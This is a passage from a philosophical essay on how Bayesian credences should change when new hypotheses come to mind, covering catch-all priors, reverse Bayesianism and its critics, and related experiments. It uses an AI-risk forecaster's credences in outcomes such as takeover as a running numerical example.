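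Then it occurs to her that the test strips may have been contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as the other two, it is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, whose probability falls to about 0.0003. The careless kitchen is still more than three million times as probable as the careful one. An inspector who had closed the restaurant because of the 0.9999997 would have relied on a probability that held only if the strips were clean.

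Her results did contain a warning, because five positives were very improbable under both of her original hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn think such an improbable result may lead someone to look for another hypothesis, but they treat the decision to look as outside their model.

They recommend a hybrid. The inspector stays silent about the catch-all while she works with a settled list, and switches to the vocal version when a new hypothesis arrives. She then has to decide what prior the new hypothesis should have had before the evidence came in, and recalculate. The silent version alone would let her pick any new credence that the strips are contaminated, so the five positive results might have no effect on it.

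This procedure avoids Earman's worry that repeated discoveries use up the catch-all's probability, because that probability, τ, has no numerical value to reduce. Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that the worry returns as soon as someone gives τ a value. They also allow τ to be extremely close to 1, so a person can think every listed theory is almost certainly false and still rank the theories by how well the evidence supports them.

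By doing this, they lose a standard Bayesian guarantee. Ordinarily, someone who starts with the true hypothesis on her list can expect her predictions to converge on those of the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the procedure does not preserve this guarantee, and gives a revised procedure that preserves a version of it. The guarantee can fail when people keep adding false hypotheses devised to fit the evidence already in. A long-run guarantee matters less for AI forecasts, since the transition to advanced AI will probably happen only once. But forecasters face the same problem when someone proposes a new route to catastrophe after reading the latest incident reports, because the proposal will fit those reports well whether or not it is true.

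### What a conditional probability of catastrophe leaves open

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a probability of 0.10 on the supposition that her list is complete, meaning that one of the listed outcomes will happen. Let w be the probability that none of them will, and c the probability of catastrophe in that case. Then:

outright probability of catastrophe = (1 − w) × 0.10 + w × c

If w is 0.2, the listed outcomes contribute 0.08 to the outright probability of catastrophe. The unlisted outcomes contribute nothing if none of them is catastrophic and 0.2 if all of them are, so the outright probability lies between 0.08 and 0.28.

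| Probability that the outcome is unlisted (w) | Lowest outright probability | Highest outright probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.145 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| No value given | above 0 | below 1 |

The last row gives Wenmackers and Romeijn's position. They accept that their model covers only conditional belief, which they call "biting the bullet". If someone who holds this view gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, that figure assumes that one of the listed outcomes will occur, so it is compatible with almost any unconditional probability of catastrophe.

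A forecaster who assumes only that w is at most 0.2 can still bound the outright probability between 0.08 and 0.28, whatever the value of c. A rough estimate of c would narrow the range.

Conditional probabilities make coherence easier, both at one time and as the list grows. Suppose that after her colleague speaks, the forecaster gives gradual loss of control a credence of 0.1 and, following Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, multiplies each old credence by 0.9. Takeover falls to 0.18, and her credence in catastrophe is 0.28 given the four outcomes. Given the original three, it is still 0.18 divided by 0.9, or 0.2. She can hold both credences at once because they are conditional on different lists. Likewise, two forecasters who both say 10 per cent may not agree if one has listed three outcomes and the other ten.

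### Whether a conditional number answers the question

Salmon's ratio is enough for decisions that require only a comparison. A physicist can use it to choose which of two theories to work on, and a foundation can use it to divide a fixed budget between two known AI risks if its money would do equal good against either.

A government deciding whether to halt an AI project needs more than a conditional probability. Suppose it would halt the project if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 0.15. A conditional probability of 0.10 is below that limit, but if the unlisted outcomes have probability 0.2, the outright probability could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.28, depending on how likely those outcomes are to be catastrophic. If an unlisted outcome occurs, the supposition behind the estimate is false and the bettor gets a refund, but the government still suffers the damage if that outcome destroys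 the country.

People who ask how likely an AI catastrophe is usually want the probability that it happens by any route, including routes no one has thought of. A probability conditional on the listed outcomes is a reasonable answer to a different question, and it misleads when a forecaster reports it without the condition. Stating the condition fixes this but still doesn't answer the original question.

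### Whether the refusal would bar too much

Those who refuse to assign a probability to the catch-all do so because it is hard to assess. De Canson replies that many ordinary hypotheses are hard to assess too. Romanovskiy defends the refusal by arguing that the catch-all is "categorically harder". He compares it to a container of names. Nobody knows how big the container is, how many names it holds, what the names are, or what theories they stand for. A layperson who doesn't understand the Standard Model of particle physics can ask someone who does, but nobody can explain a theory that no one has conceived. Scientists also judge a theory's initial plausibility partly by its simplicity and scope, which they can't do without knowing its content.

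But Romanovskiy grants that the record of abandoned theories can justify a high credence in the catch-all for high-level theories, such as those about what matter fundamentally is. He doubts that the record helps with narrower questions, such as whether syphilis existed in Europe before the first outbreak in the fifteenth century or came from the Americas. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the difficulty of setting a prior for "other" depend on the evidence in each field, so it gives no general reason for refusing to set one. An AI forecaster could check how often earlier lists of AI outcomes left out what happened, and use that to set at least a ceiling on w.

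Salmon's complaint about the likelihood is harder to answer. He admits that listed theories can have obscure likelihoods too. If the Earth orbits the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year, and early astronomers saw no shift. The stars might have been too far away for the shift to be visible, but nobody could say how probable that was. Salmon would add the assumption of enormously distant stars to the theory, which makes it certain that astronomers would see no shift, and then judge how plausible the enlarged theory is. Nobody can do this for "other", because an unlisted possibility becomes a listed one as soon as someone spells it out, and what remains in "other" is as vague as before.

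That difference is clear in physics and food inspection, where a listed hypothesis comes with definite predictions. The inspector's careless kitchen infects 20 per cent of its dishes, but "managed transition" has no such figure. When the forecaster judged that a report of an AI system deceiving its operators had probability 0.4 under a managed transition, she was averaging over many ways a managed transition could go, most of which she had never spelled out. Her guess about "other" would be the same kind of guess with a wider margin of error. If "other" is too vague to have a likelihood, her 0.4 is doubtful too, because "managed transition" is also vague. Without the 0.4, she can't calculate how the report changes the ratio between the probabilities of managed transition and takeover.

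## The view that new outcomes should leave old ratios unchanged

Even if the forecaster distrusts her numbers, she may still have to decide what to do with them when her colleague describes gradual loss of control. Under reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø set out in papers of 2013 and 2015, she should keep the ratios between her credences in the outcomes she had already considered. Bradley has since endorsed a version of the rule, as have Wenmackers and Romeijn. The rule is meant to keep credences coherent over time, which the probability axioms don't require.

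### How the rule works

Let P be her credences before the conversation and P+ her credences after it. Take any two old possibilities A and B that cannot both be true and that each had a credence above 0. The rule is:

P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B)

Steele and Stefánsson, who put the rule in this form, apply it only to "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". They need the restriction because the probabilities of "takeover" and "no takeover" must always sum to 1. If the ratio between those probabilities had to stay at 0.2 to 0.8, takeover would have to stay at 0.2. Stagnation would likewise have to stay at 0.3 and managed transition at 0.5, leaving no probability for the new outcome.

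If the forecaster gives gradual loss of control a credence of 0.10, her three old outcomes share the remaining 0.90 in the ratio 3 to 5 to 2.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Managed transition | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| AI takeover | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Gradual loss of control | not on the list | 0.10 |
| Credence in catastrophe | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Her credence in catastrophe rises by 0.08, because the new route adds 0.10 and takeover loses 0.02. It would be 0.30 if she took the whole 0.10 from managed transition and 0.20 if she took it all from takeover, and both choices would break the rule.

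The rule doesn't determine the 0.10. If she gives gradual loss of control a credence of g, she multiplies each old credence by (1 − g), and her credence in catastrophe becomes 0.2 + 0.8g. That is about 0.21 if g is 0.01, and 0.60 if g is 0.50. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that many sets of new credences satisfy the rule, and that Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2022) had to add an assumption to single one out. So her total credence in catastrophe depends much more on g than on whether she follows the rule. With g fixed at 0.10, the total must lie between 0.20 and 0.30, whichever old outcomes she takes the 0.10 from.

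The rule is stricter when new awareness only splits an old outcome into finer ones. If the colleague had pointed out that a takeover could come from one system or from many acting together, the three old outcomes would still cover everything on her list. Their probabilities would still have to sum to 1 in the ratio 3 to 5 to 2, so she would have to keep them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, though she could divide the 0.2 for takeover as she liked.

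### Bradley's argument from conservative change

Steele and Stefánsson call the conservative part of conditionalisation "rigidity": a person's credences conditional on what she has learned stay the same. In his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley extends rigidity to awareness growth. He argues that a person who changes her mind no more than she has to will keep her old credences as her new credences conditional on one of the old possibilities being true.

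The forecaster meets this demand, because multiplying every old credence by 0.90 leaves her credences conditional on her original three outcomes at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. If she later became certain that people will not gradually lose control, conditionalisation would restore her original credences. Karni and Vierø called the rule "reverse" Bayesianism because it adds an outcome and scales the old credences down, whereas conditionalisation removes outcomes and scales up the credences in those that remain.

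The argument is appealing because the colleague seems to have said nothing that favours stagnation over takeover, or the reverse. Steele and Stefánsson grant that the same reasoning is intuitive in their cinema example. Someone who thinks the film is twice as likely to be in German as in French has no obvious reason to change that ratio after realising the film could be a drama.

But the argument requires the discovery to bear equally on every old possibility, which is harder for the forecaster to accept. Gradual loss of control begins much as a managed transition does, with very capable AI and no system seizing power. She may realise that some of the futures she had pictured as managed transitions would have ended with people unable to take decisions back. If so, she should lower the probability of a managed transition by more than a tenth of its value and leave the probability of stagnation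 unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples to the rule involve discoveries that bear unequally on the old possibilities.

### Karni and Vierø's derivation from preferences

Karni and Vierø work in a tradition of economics that infers credences from choices. Their model has acts, consequences and states, where a state determines the consequence of every act. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drug company choosing between two research programmes. Each programme will either produce a treatment for condition Y or fail, so there are four states: both succeed, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

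The company then realises that either programme might instead produce a treatment for condition Z. Each programme now has three possible consequences, so there are nine states. Four are the original states, and each of the five new ones is incompatible with all four. If the company had thought of a third programme instead, each of the original states would have split in two. In this model, then, a new consequence expands the state space and a new act refines it.

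Karni and Vierø assume that a person maximises expected utility at every level of awareness, and they add axioms that connect her preferences at different levels. The main idea is that her preferences "conditional on the prior state space" should not change when her awareness grows. Another axiom requires that a discovery not change her attitude to risk.

The forecaster's bets show how fixed preferences produce fixed ratios. Suppose she values money in proportion to the amount. She is then indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 dollars if there is a takeover and one that pays 40 dollars if there is a managed transition, because 0.2 × 100 and 0.5 × 40 are both 20. Neither ticket pays anything if people gradually lose control, so the axioms require her to stay indifferent after her colleague speaks. This means that:

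P+(takeover) × 100 = P+(managed transition) × 40

The ratio between the two is therefore still 2 to 5, and the same reasoning applies to any other pair of old outcomes. The axiom about risk is needed because a discovery might otherwise change how much more she values 100 dollars than 40. She could then stay indifferent between the tickets even though the ratio of her credences had changed.

The derivation is valid, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the rule. Someone who thinks the discovery should make managed transition less likely relative to takeover will also think the forecaster should now prefer the takeover ticket. The derivation does show which kinds of case the rule suits. Steele and Stefánsson accept that it is arguably sound within Karni and Vierø's model, where each state is a complete specification and a new consequence can't turn out to have been part of an old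 one. "Managed transition" loosely describes many possible futures, so a newly discovered outcome can turn out to be one of them.

In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended the model to people who suspect they are missing something. They added a residual consequence, which Becker and colleagues explain as "something other than what the decision-maker can describe". In this version, the drug company starts with nine states and can fully describe only four of them. The ratio rule covers only the states it can fully describe. The model allows credence in the residual to fall or rise after a discovery.

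Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine whether discoveries should use up the catch-all's probability. Suppose the forecaster had assigned 0.10 to "other" and 0.27, 0.45 and 0.18 to her named outcomes, and now assigns 0.04 to gradual loss of control. She could take the 0.04 from "other" and leave the three named credences alone, or keep "other" at 0.10 and shrink the three to 0.258, 0.43 and 0.172. Both revisions keep those three in the ratio 3 to 5 to 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

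### Discoveries that bring evidence with them

New ideas often arrive together with evidence. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) describes a patient who knows that he has disease A, B or C and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that researchers have found two variants of C, and that the second, C2, would have left markers that his tests don't show. The patient cannot conditionalise on "not C2", because he had never assigned C2 a probability.

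Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, divides the change into two steps. The patient first spreads his old credences over the finer list without changing their totals, for instance by splitting C's 1/4 equally between its variants. He then conditionalises in the usual way.

| Disease | Before the call | After splitting C | After ruling out C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/7 |
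| C1 | 1/4 for C as a whole | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| C2 | | 1/8 | 0 |

A remains twice as probable as B. A was also twice as probable as C, but it is now four times as probable because the evidence ruled out part of C. In general, the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities must stay the same if the evidence rules out no part of either. If it rules out part of one, the ratio can change only in favour of the other. If the discovery brings no evidence, every old credence stays the same.

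Extended Bayesianism assumes one fixed set of states that people divide more finely as their awareness grows. It also requires any old possibility with a credence of 0 to stay at 0. The forecaster could therefore apply the rule to gradual loss of control only if she had already given some credence to "none of my three outcomes", so she would still need the catch-all.

Some evidence rules out part of every old possibility. Suppose the forecaster learns that AI companies have for a year let their systems choose their own training data, a practice she had never thought of. Any of her three outcomes could have happened with or without the practice, so the news rules out the "without" part of all three. Piermont shows that his rule then barely restricts her new credences. He calls such a discovery a paradigm shift and thinks the rule should not constrain her credences here, since her old ones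 have no bearing on how the practice relates to each outcome. That is reasonable, but much of the news about AI is of this kind, and the rule gives forecasters very little guidance on it.

*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) argues that a new idea can be informative even when no evidence comes with it. In its example, a man who is fairly sure he understands a situation sees a woman act oddly in it and concludes that she is not rational. He then becomes aware of something he had missed, and now thinks it more likely that she had a good reason, although he has learned nothing else about her. The paper's model gives people "shadow propositions", which stand for things they suspect they are unaware of. When they discover something, they rule out the possibilities in which there was nothing left to discover.

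The same thing could happen to the forecaster. Suppose she had been 80 per cent confident that she had overlooked nothing important about AI. On the assumption that she hadn't, she put managed transition at 0.55 and takeover at 0.15. On the assumption that she had, she put them at 0.30 and 0.40, reasoning that people find it harder to control what they misunderstand. Stagnation was 0.30 either way. Weighting these figures by her confidence gives her old credences of 0.50 in managed transition and 0.20 in takeover. Her colleague's remark shows her that she had overlooked something, so she moves to 0.30 and 0.40, and the ratio of managed transition to takeover changes from 5:2 to 3:4. If she then adds gradual loss of control at 0.10 and scales the others down, her credence in catastrophe is 0.46, compared with 0.28 from the simple use of the rule.

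A reverse Bayesian can reply that the forecaster first learned that she had missed something, which is ordinary conditionalisation, and then added an outcome, which left the ratios alone. This defends the rule but makes it much less useful. Anyone who hears a good new idea also learns that she hadn't thought of it, so she can never assume that her old ratios will stay the same.

### Schipper's case for sometimes dropping the old credences

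In a draft note dated October 2025, Schipper asks why someone should keep her ratios after learning that the list she based them on was incomplete. He models her doubt as uncertainty about which set of credences is right. She acts on the set she thinks most probable, a procedure he adapts from the economist Pietro Ortoleva.

In a version of his example, a woman is 90 per cent confident in a set that gives some proposition p a credence of 1/2, and 10 per cent confident in a set that gives p a credence of 2/3. She acts on the first set. She then becomes aware of another proposition, q. Reverse Bayesianism allows the first set many successors, which agree about p and differ about q. Suppose she spreads her 90 per cent evenly over ten of them, so that each has 9 per cent. She considers only one successor to the second set, and it keeps the full 10 per cent. It is now the most probable single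 set, so she adopts it, and her credence in p moves from 1/2 to 2/3. She has obeyed reverse Bayesianism at every step, including in her credences about the sets, yet an observer would say that she had broken it. (The figures Schipper prints for the winning successor put p at 3/4, which looks like a slip. A successor he uses earlier in the note has p at 2/3 and serves the purpose.)

The result depends on her adopting a single set and on her having divided one set's successors more finely than the other's. If she instead averaged over all the sets, weighting each by her confidence in it, her credence in p would be about 0.52 both before and after. Schipper himself says that adopting a single set gives the model a "non-Bayesian flavor".

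Schipper also has an informal reason for doubting the rule, independent of the example. He thinks the rule suits discoveries that leave a person's outlook otherwise intact, such as an additional prize in a lottery, better than it suits "transformative" ideas, a term he takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. A forecaster who had thought of AI risk only as rebellion by machines might rethink every outcome on her list after learning about gradual loss of control. She would then have little reason to keep the old ratios between their probabilities. He still thinks reverse Bayesianism's best days are ahead, mainly because it helps economists work out how contracts should change when one party becomes aware of new possibilities.

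### Laboratory tests

Becker and colleagues ran what they believe were the first experiments on how people revise their beliefs after an unforeseen event. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. The participants estimated the probability of each prize, and the experimenters paid them in a way that rewarded honest estimates. The experimenters then brought out a second, previously hidden urn of 15 balls, worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. They showed the participants one of these balls, tipped all 15 into the first urn, and asked for new estimates.

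In some sessions the experimenters had said that the first urn contained "two and only two prizes". In the others they had warned that they might add new balls. Across the four groups, the average change in the ratio between the two old prizes ranged from −0.039 to 0.016, against a true ratio of 0.67. The change was statistically significant only in the group that was warned and then saw the high prize, and even there the average change was tiny. Participants did react to the new balls, lowering their estimates for the old prizes by between 7.5 and 13.6 percentage points.

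Individual responses varied a good deal around these averages. Only 68 of 343 people kept the ratio exactly, and most of the rest shifted it slightly. In the group with the significant result, 61 people shifted it in one direction and 29 in the other.

The experiment also measured how much probability people left for prizes they hadn't seen. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 gave estimates that summed to exactly 100 per cent and so left nothing. This included 182 of the 193 people who had heard the warning. The experimenters had not asked about unseen prizes, and some people may have made their answers sum to 100 out of habit. Those who heard the warning also wanted more money to give up their draw from the urn, about 135 to 138 tokens compared with 110 for the others, which suggests that some of them did expect something new. (People often ask more for a gamble when they know less about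 it, so this is only weak evidence.)

In the second experiment, 174 people at Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns containing two to four colours. The researchers had planned for 300 people, but the pandemic stopped them. After every draw, participants estimated how many marbles the urn held of each colour seen so far and of all the colours not yet seen. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the nine tests found that the ratios had changed significantly. Many people kept the ratios by leaving their old estimates alone, and a button that filled in their previous answer made this easy. When the third colour appeared in the last urn, for example, 78 of 173 people kept the ratio, and 44 of them had changed neither estimate. About a third still expected an unseen colour after the final draw.

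In conference slides also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) add that, after seeing a new colour, participants gave it and the remaining unseen colours more total probability than they had given all unseen colours before. The researchers class this as unpacking bias, which Yudkowsky warned the traders in his market about. But some increase was reasonable, because drawing a marble of an unseen colour is evidence that such marbles are more common than one had thought.

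Results like these can't establish that people ought to follow reverse Bayesianism. People regularly violate conditionalisation in experiments, and Bayesians don't take this as a reason to give it up, so they can't treat obedience as a reason to adopt a rule either. The experiments do show that ordinary people can roughly follow the rule without instruction, which answers the worry that it demands too much calculation. But the design also made the rule's answer correct. The experimenters had told participants enough to work out that none of the added balls was worth 80 or 190 tokens, so the ratio between the probabilities of those prizes could not have changed. A ball worth 15 tokens is also hardly an unconceived possibility, since any participant could have thought of it. Becker and colleagues themselves say that a truly unforeseeable event is almost impossible to produce in a laboratory.

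Karni and Vierø's derivation assumes that becoming aware of more outcomes leaves a person's attitude to risk unchanged. Schipper mentions two earlier studies of this assumption. Ma and Schipper (2017) could not reject it, and Araujo and Piermont (2023) report related results. Ma and Schipper's participants became aware only of additional lottery outcomes, so their study does not cover transformative ideas either.

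The registration for a third experiment, Becker (2023), *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, acknowledges a further weakness in the first two. Reverse Bayesianism predicts no change in the ratios, so someone who follows it looks the same as someone who isn't paying attention. In the new design, 241 people drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the mix of colours might change after the 30th, 20th or 10th draw. Half of them also knew that any new mix would have five equally common colours. An attentive reverse Bayesian who suspects that the mix has changed should give up the old ratios, because the earlier draws then provide little evidence about the current mix.

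In the published paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), participants followed the rule when the new situation still contained parts of the old one. When a complete change was possible, they eventually replaced their old view of the situation with a different one. They seem to have kept their ratios only while they had reason to think that the old relationships still held. In the first experiment, the experimenters gave them that reason in describing the balls, but someone forecasting AI outcomes has to judge whether a new outcome leaves the old relationships unchanged.

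## The view that no general rule governs the change

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that no general rule can replace that judgement. She must stay coherent at each moment, but they argue that she need not carry any particular part of her old opinions over to the new list, not even the ratios between her credences.

### Discoveries that favour one old possibility over another

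On their account, reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new idea is a reason to favour one old possibility over another. Nineteenth-century physicists had opinions about whether everyone who measured the speed of light would get 300,000 kilometres per second or whether the result would depend on how fast the measurer was moving, but they had never thought of the special theory of relativity. When Einstein introduced it and they came to accept it, they grew more confident, relative to the alternative, that the measured speed is always the same.

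A defender of the rule can object that physicists accepted relativity because of arguments and experiments, so much of the change in their probabilities came from ordinary evidence. An everyday example is harder to explain this way. You see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late. You conclude that the two are having an affair, rather than being warm friends or acquaintances. Another friend then points out that they might have met to plan a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship than it did before.

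An invented example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose you could think of no innocent reason for the evening visit, so you judged it very unlikely unless there was an affair. The party would be an innocent reason, but only if the two people were warm friends.

| Relationship | Credence before the visit | Likelihood of the visit | Credence after the visit | Likelihood once you think of the party | Revised credence |
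|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Warm friends | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Acquaintances | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The odds of an affair against a warm friendship fall from about 4:1 to 5:6, even though you have seen nothing new and have only reconsidered how well the visit fits with friendship.

Their last example returns to the cinema and concerns refinement, where reverse Bayesianism requires every old credence to stay the same. You start with a credence of 0.5 each in thriller and comedy. Then you realise that the difficulty of the film's language matters. It also occurs to you that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. If you now give easy language 0.8, and think a thriller has probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult, your credence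 in a thriller rises to 0.62.

### Whether the examples hide something else

The defender might say that the propositions have changed. "They are having an affair" meant one thing before you thought of the party and means another now, so the rule does not apply to it. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because from your own point of view you are asking the same question about your partner as you were an hour ago. The defence also removes most of the rule's interest, since if new awareness always produces new propositions, there are no old ratios left to preserve.

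In the cinema example, the defender can say that you merely corrected a mistake. You already knew what the owner was like, so you should have expected a simple film, and therefore a thriller, all along. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had not considered language as one way a film can be simple. You already had most of what the inference required, but you also needed this new idea.

The most serious defence of the rule splits each example into two steps. First your awareness grows, which doesn't change the ratios between your probabilities, and then you learn something further, which does. The rule applies only to the first step. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would be a spontaneous change of mind that is hard to justify as learning.

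Sometimes there is a real second step. In Piermont's example, the patient hears about a variant of his disease and also learns that his tests rule it out. But you could have thought of the surprise party yourself, with no evidence arriving. Discovering that you had overlooked something does give you some new information, as Halpern and Piermont suggest, but that alone would not give you a reason to lower your credence in the affair rather than in the friendship. The defender could say that some other norm governs the second step, but that norm would then determine where your credences end up, and the defender has not said what it is.

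### Why the old and the new are hard to separate

Steele and Stefánsson explain the failures with a model of a person's awareness context, their term for what she is aware of at a given time. The model starts from a set of basic propositions, such as "French", "German", "thriller" and "comedy". Each possibility assigns true or false to every proposition. These four propositions allow sixteen assignments, and the person keeps those she regards as consistent. If she thinks the film must have exactly one of the two languages and one of the two genres, she keeps four.

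When she thinks of easy and difficult language, she has six basic propositions and eight consistent assignments. "Thriller" used to cover two possibilities and now covers four, each of which also specifies whether the language is easy or difficult. None of the old possibilities is strictly in the new space, because each was an assignment over four propositions rather than six. Awareness growth therefore replaces the possibility space and changes how every proposition relates to the others. Conditionalisation clearly separates the credence that learning changes directly from the conditional credences that it leaves alone, but Steele and Stefánsson find no such separation in awareness growth.

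Steele and Stefánsson also test a conservative principle they call Awareness Rigidity. It is in effect Bradley's requirement that a person's new credences, on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true, equal her old credences. In a refinement this means keeping all her old credences, so the cinema example counts against it. The principle fits the special relativity example better. Physicists could keep their old credences about light on the supposition that one of the old theories was true, and still become more confident overall that the measured speed of light never varies, because the new theory implies it. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether anyone can rationally violate the principle in an expansion.

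Steele and Stefánsson conclude that a person need not hold any of her credences fixed, but the model does not fully support that conclusion. Every proposition in the space, not only "thriller", covers different possibilities after the change, including propositions with no connection to language. Yet Steele and Stefánsson accept that ratios should stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison. And a person who used de Canson's fixed possibility space, in which nothing gets replaced, would have just as much reason to raise her credence in a thriller. The examples provide most of the case against the rule, while the model helps explain why nobody can tell from the structure of the possibilities which credences a discovery will affect.

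### Mahtani's two cases

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two cases in which the rule fails in a different way. In one, the Other Tenant, you are staying at a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that another tenant may live there.

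Reverse Bayesianism requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to stay in the ratio 1 to 1. But the singer is a tenant if the singer is Bob or the other tenant, so:

P+(a tenant) = P+(Bob) + P+(other tenant)

The credences in "a tenant" and "Bob" can be equal only if the credence in the other tenant is 0. Limiting the rule to pairs that cannot both be true doesn't help. The landlord and "a tenant" are such a pair, and together they cover every possibility, so each must stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob are also such a pair, so Bob must have 0.5 too, which again leaves 0 for the other tenant.

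Mahtani also tests a repair by Steele and Stefánsson, restricted reverse Bayesianism, which they did not design for cases like hers. It preserves the ratio between two old possibilities only if the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to comparing them. The discovery is irrelevant if the new possibility rules out both of them, or if they would keep their old ratio on the supposition that the new possibility is true. The other tenant's singing would rule out both the landlord and Bob, so their credences must stay equal. It would not rule out "a tenant", so that credence can rise. If you give the other tenant 0.2, the landlord and Bob fall to 0.4 each and "a tenant" rises to 0.6, which seems right.

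In the Other Tails case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0.5 to the lion. You then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Stonehenge would rule out both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule keeps the credences in those two equal. If you give Stonehenge 0.2, heads falls to 0.4 and tails rises to 0.6. But the coin is fair, and the picture on one side doesn't affect how it lands. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the credence for Stonehenge should come only from the lion.

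| | The Other Tenant | The Other Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| After, by the restricted rule | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Heads 0.4, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| After, by good sense | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The two cases have the same old credences and the same logical relations among the propositions. Any rule that depends only on these must give the same result in both cases, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

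You gave tails 0.5 because the coin is fair, whatever picture is on the tails side, but you gave the landlord 0.5 because you could think of two people who might be singing. If you had known that the landlord takes half of all the showers in the flat, you should have kept the landlord at 0.5 too.

Mahtani instead explains the change by saying that you already had attitudes towards the possibilities you had not thought of. Suppose you run the kitchen tap, and the singer shouts at the landlord to sort out the water because "Bob and I are your tenants". You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed there and took it to be a cosy flat for two. Mahtani thinks only a difference in your earlier attitudes can explain the difference in your reactions, even though the other tenant had not occurred to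 you in either case. If those attitudes were credences, and some evidence such as the tone of the singing made you think of another tenant, ordinary conditionalisation can explain the change.

She admits that she only hints at an account of the cases where an idea arrives without evidence. She also sets aside radically new concepts, for which a person may have no earlier attitude. The forecaster could ask herself how surprised she would have been, before her colleague raised the possibility, to see people gradually lose control. Her answer would help her judge how much credence to give that outcome. The test is less useful for an outcome that she could not have understood.

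### The same form in the AI example

The forecaster's credences have the same form as those in Mahtani's cases. Takeover was the only catastrophe on her list, so "catastrophe" and "takeover" each had 0.2, just as "a tenant" and "Bob" each had 0.5. Gradual loss of control would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. If she keeps "catastrophe" and "takeover" in the ratio 1 to 1, gradual loss of control must have a credence of 0, even though the rule was supposed to make room for it. Restricting the rule to basic propositions does not avoid this result, because "catastrophe" contains no "not", "and" or "or".

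When she applied the rule earlier, she kept the ratios among her three outcomes, and her credence in catastrophe rose to 0.28. This treats her case like the flat. She could instead treat it like the coin by holding catastrophe at 0.2 and taking the whole 0.10 for gradual loss of control out of takeover. The restricted rule gives 0.28 because of the form of her credences, but the same form produced the wrong answer about the coin. To choose between 0.20 and 0.28, she has to ask why she gave catastrophe 0.2.

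### Roussos's two stages

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to these cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In awareness revision, a person works out what her new propositions are and which of them to identify with which old ones. In belief extension, she assigns credences to them. Reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and can be applied only after the first is complete. Roussos gives a formal model of the first stage and reformulates the rule to take its result as input.

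In the flat example, the idea might be that you had been reasoning about particular people, and "a tenant" was another name for Bob. The old proposition therefore carries over as "Bob", and the ratio rule keeps Bob as probable as the landlord. In the coin example, you had been reasoning about the two sides, and "lion" was another name for tails, so the old proposition carries over as "tails" and the rule keeps tails as probable as heads. The ratio rule is the same in both cases, and the answers differ because the old propositions are identified with new ones in different ways.

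This is an improvement because it removes the contradiction that forced the probability of the new possibility to 0. But the decision that separates the flat from the coin now falls in the first stage, and Roussos's model leaves open how people should make it. He proposes that they preserve whatever earlier reasoning the discovery has not disturbed, but he spells this out only for a special case and describes the proposal as partial. For the forecaster, this means asking whether "catastrophe" had been another name for takeover or a category with a probability of its own. That is the right question, but she must answer it before she can learn anything about the total from the rule.

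Roussos also means his proposal to handle Mahtani's cases, but the surprise party poses another difficulty. After the remark, you know which relationship "affair" refers to, and only the strength of the visit's support for an affair has changed. So his proposal answers the charge that the rule contradicts itself, but it does not show that the rule holds whenever someone has identified her propositions correctly.

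### What betting and accuracy arguments require

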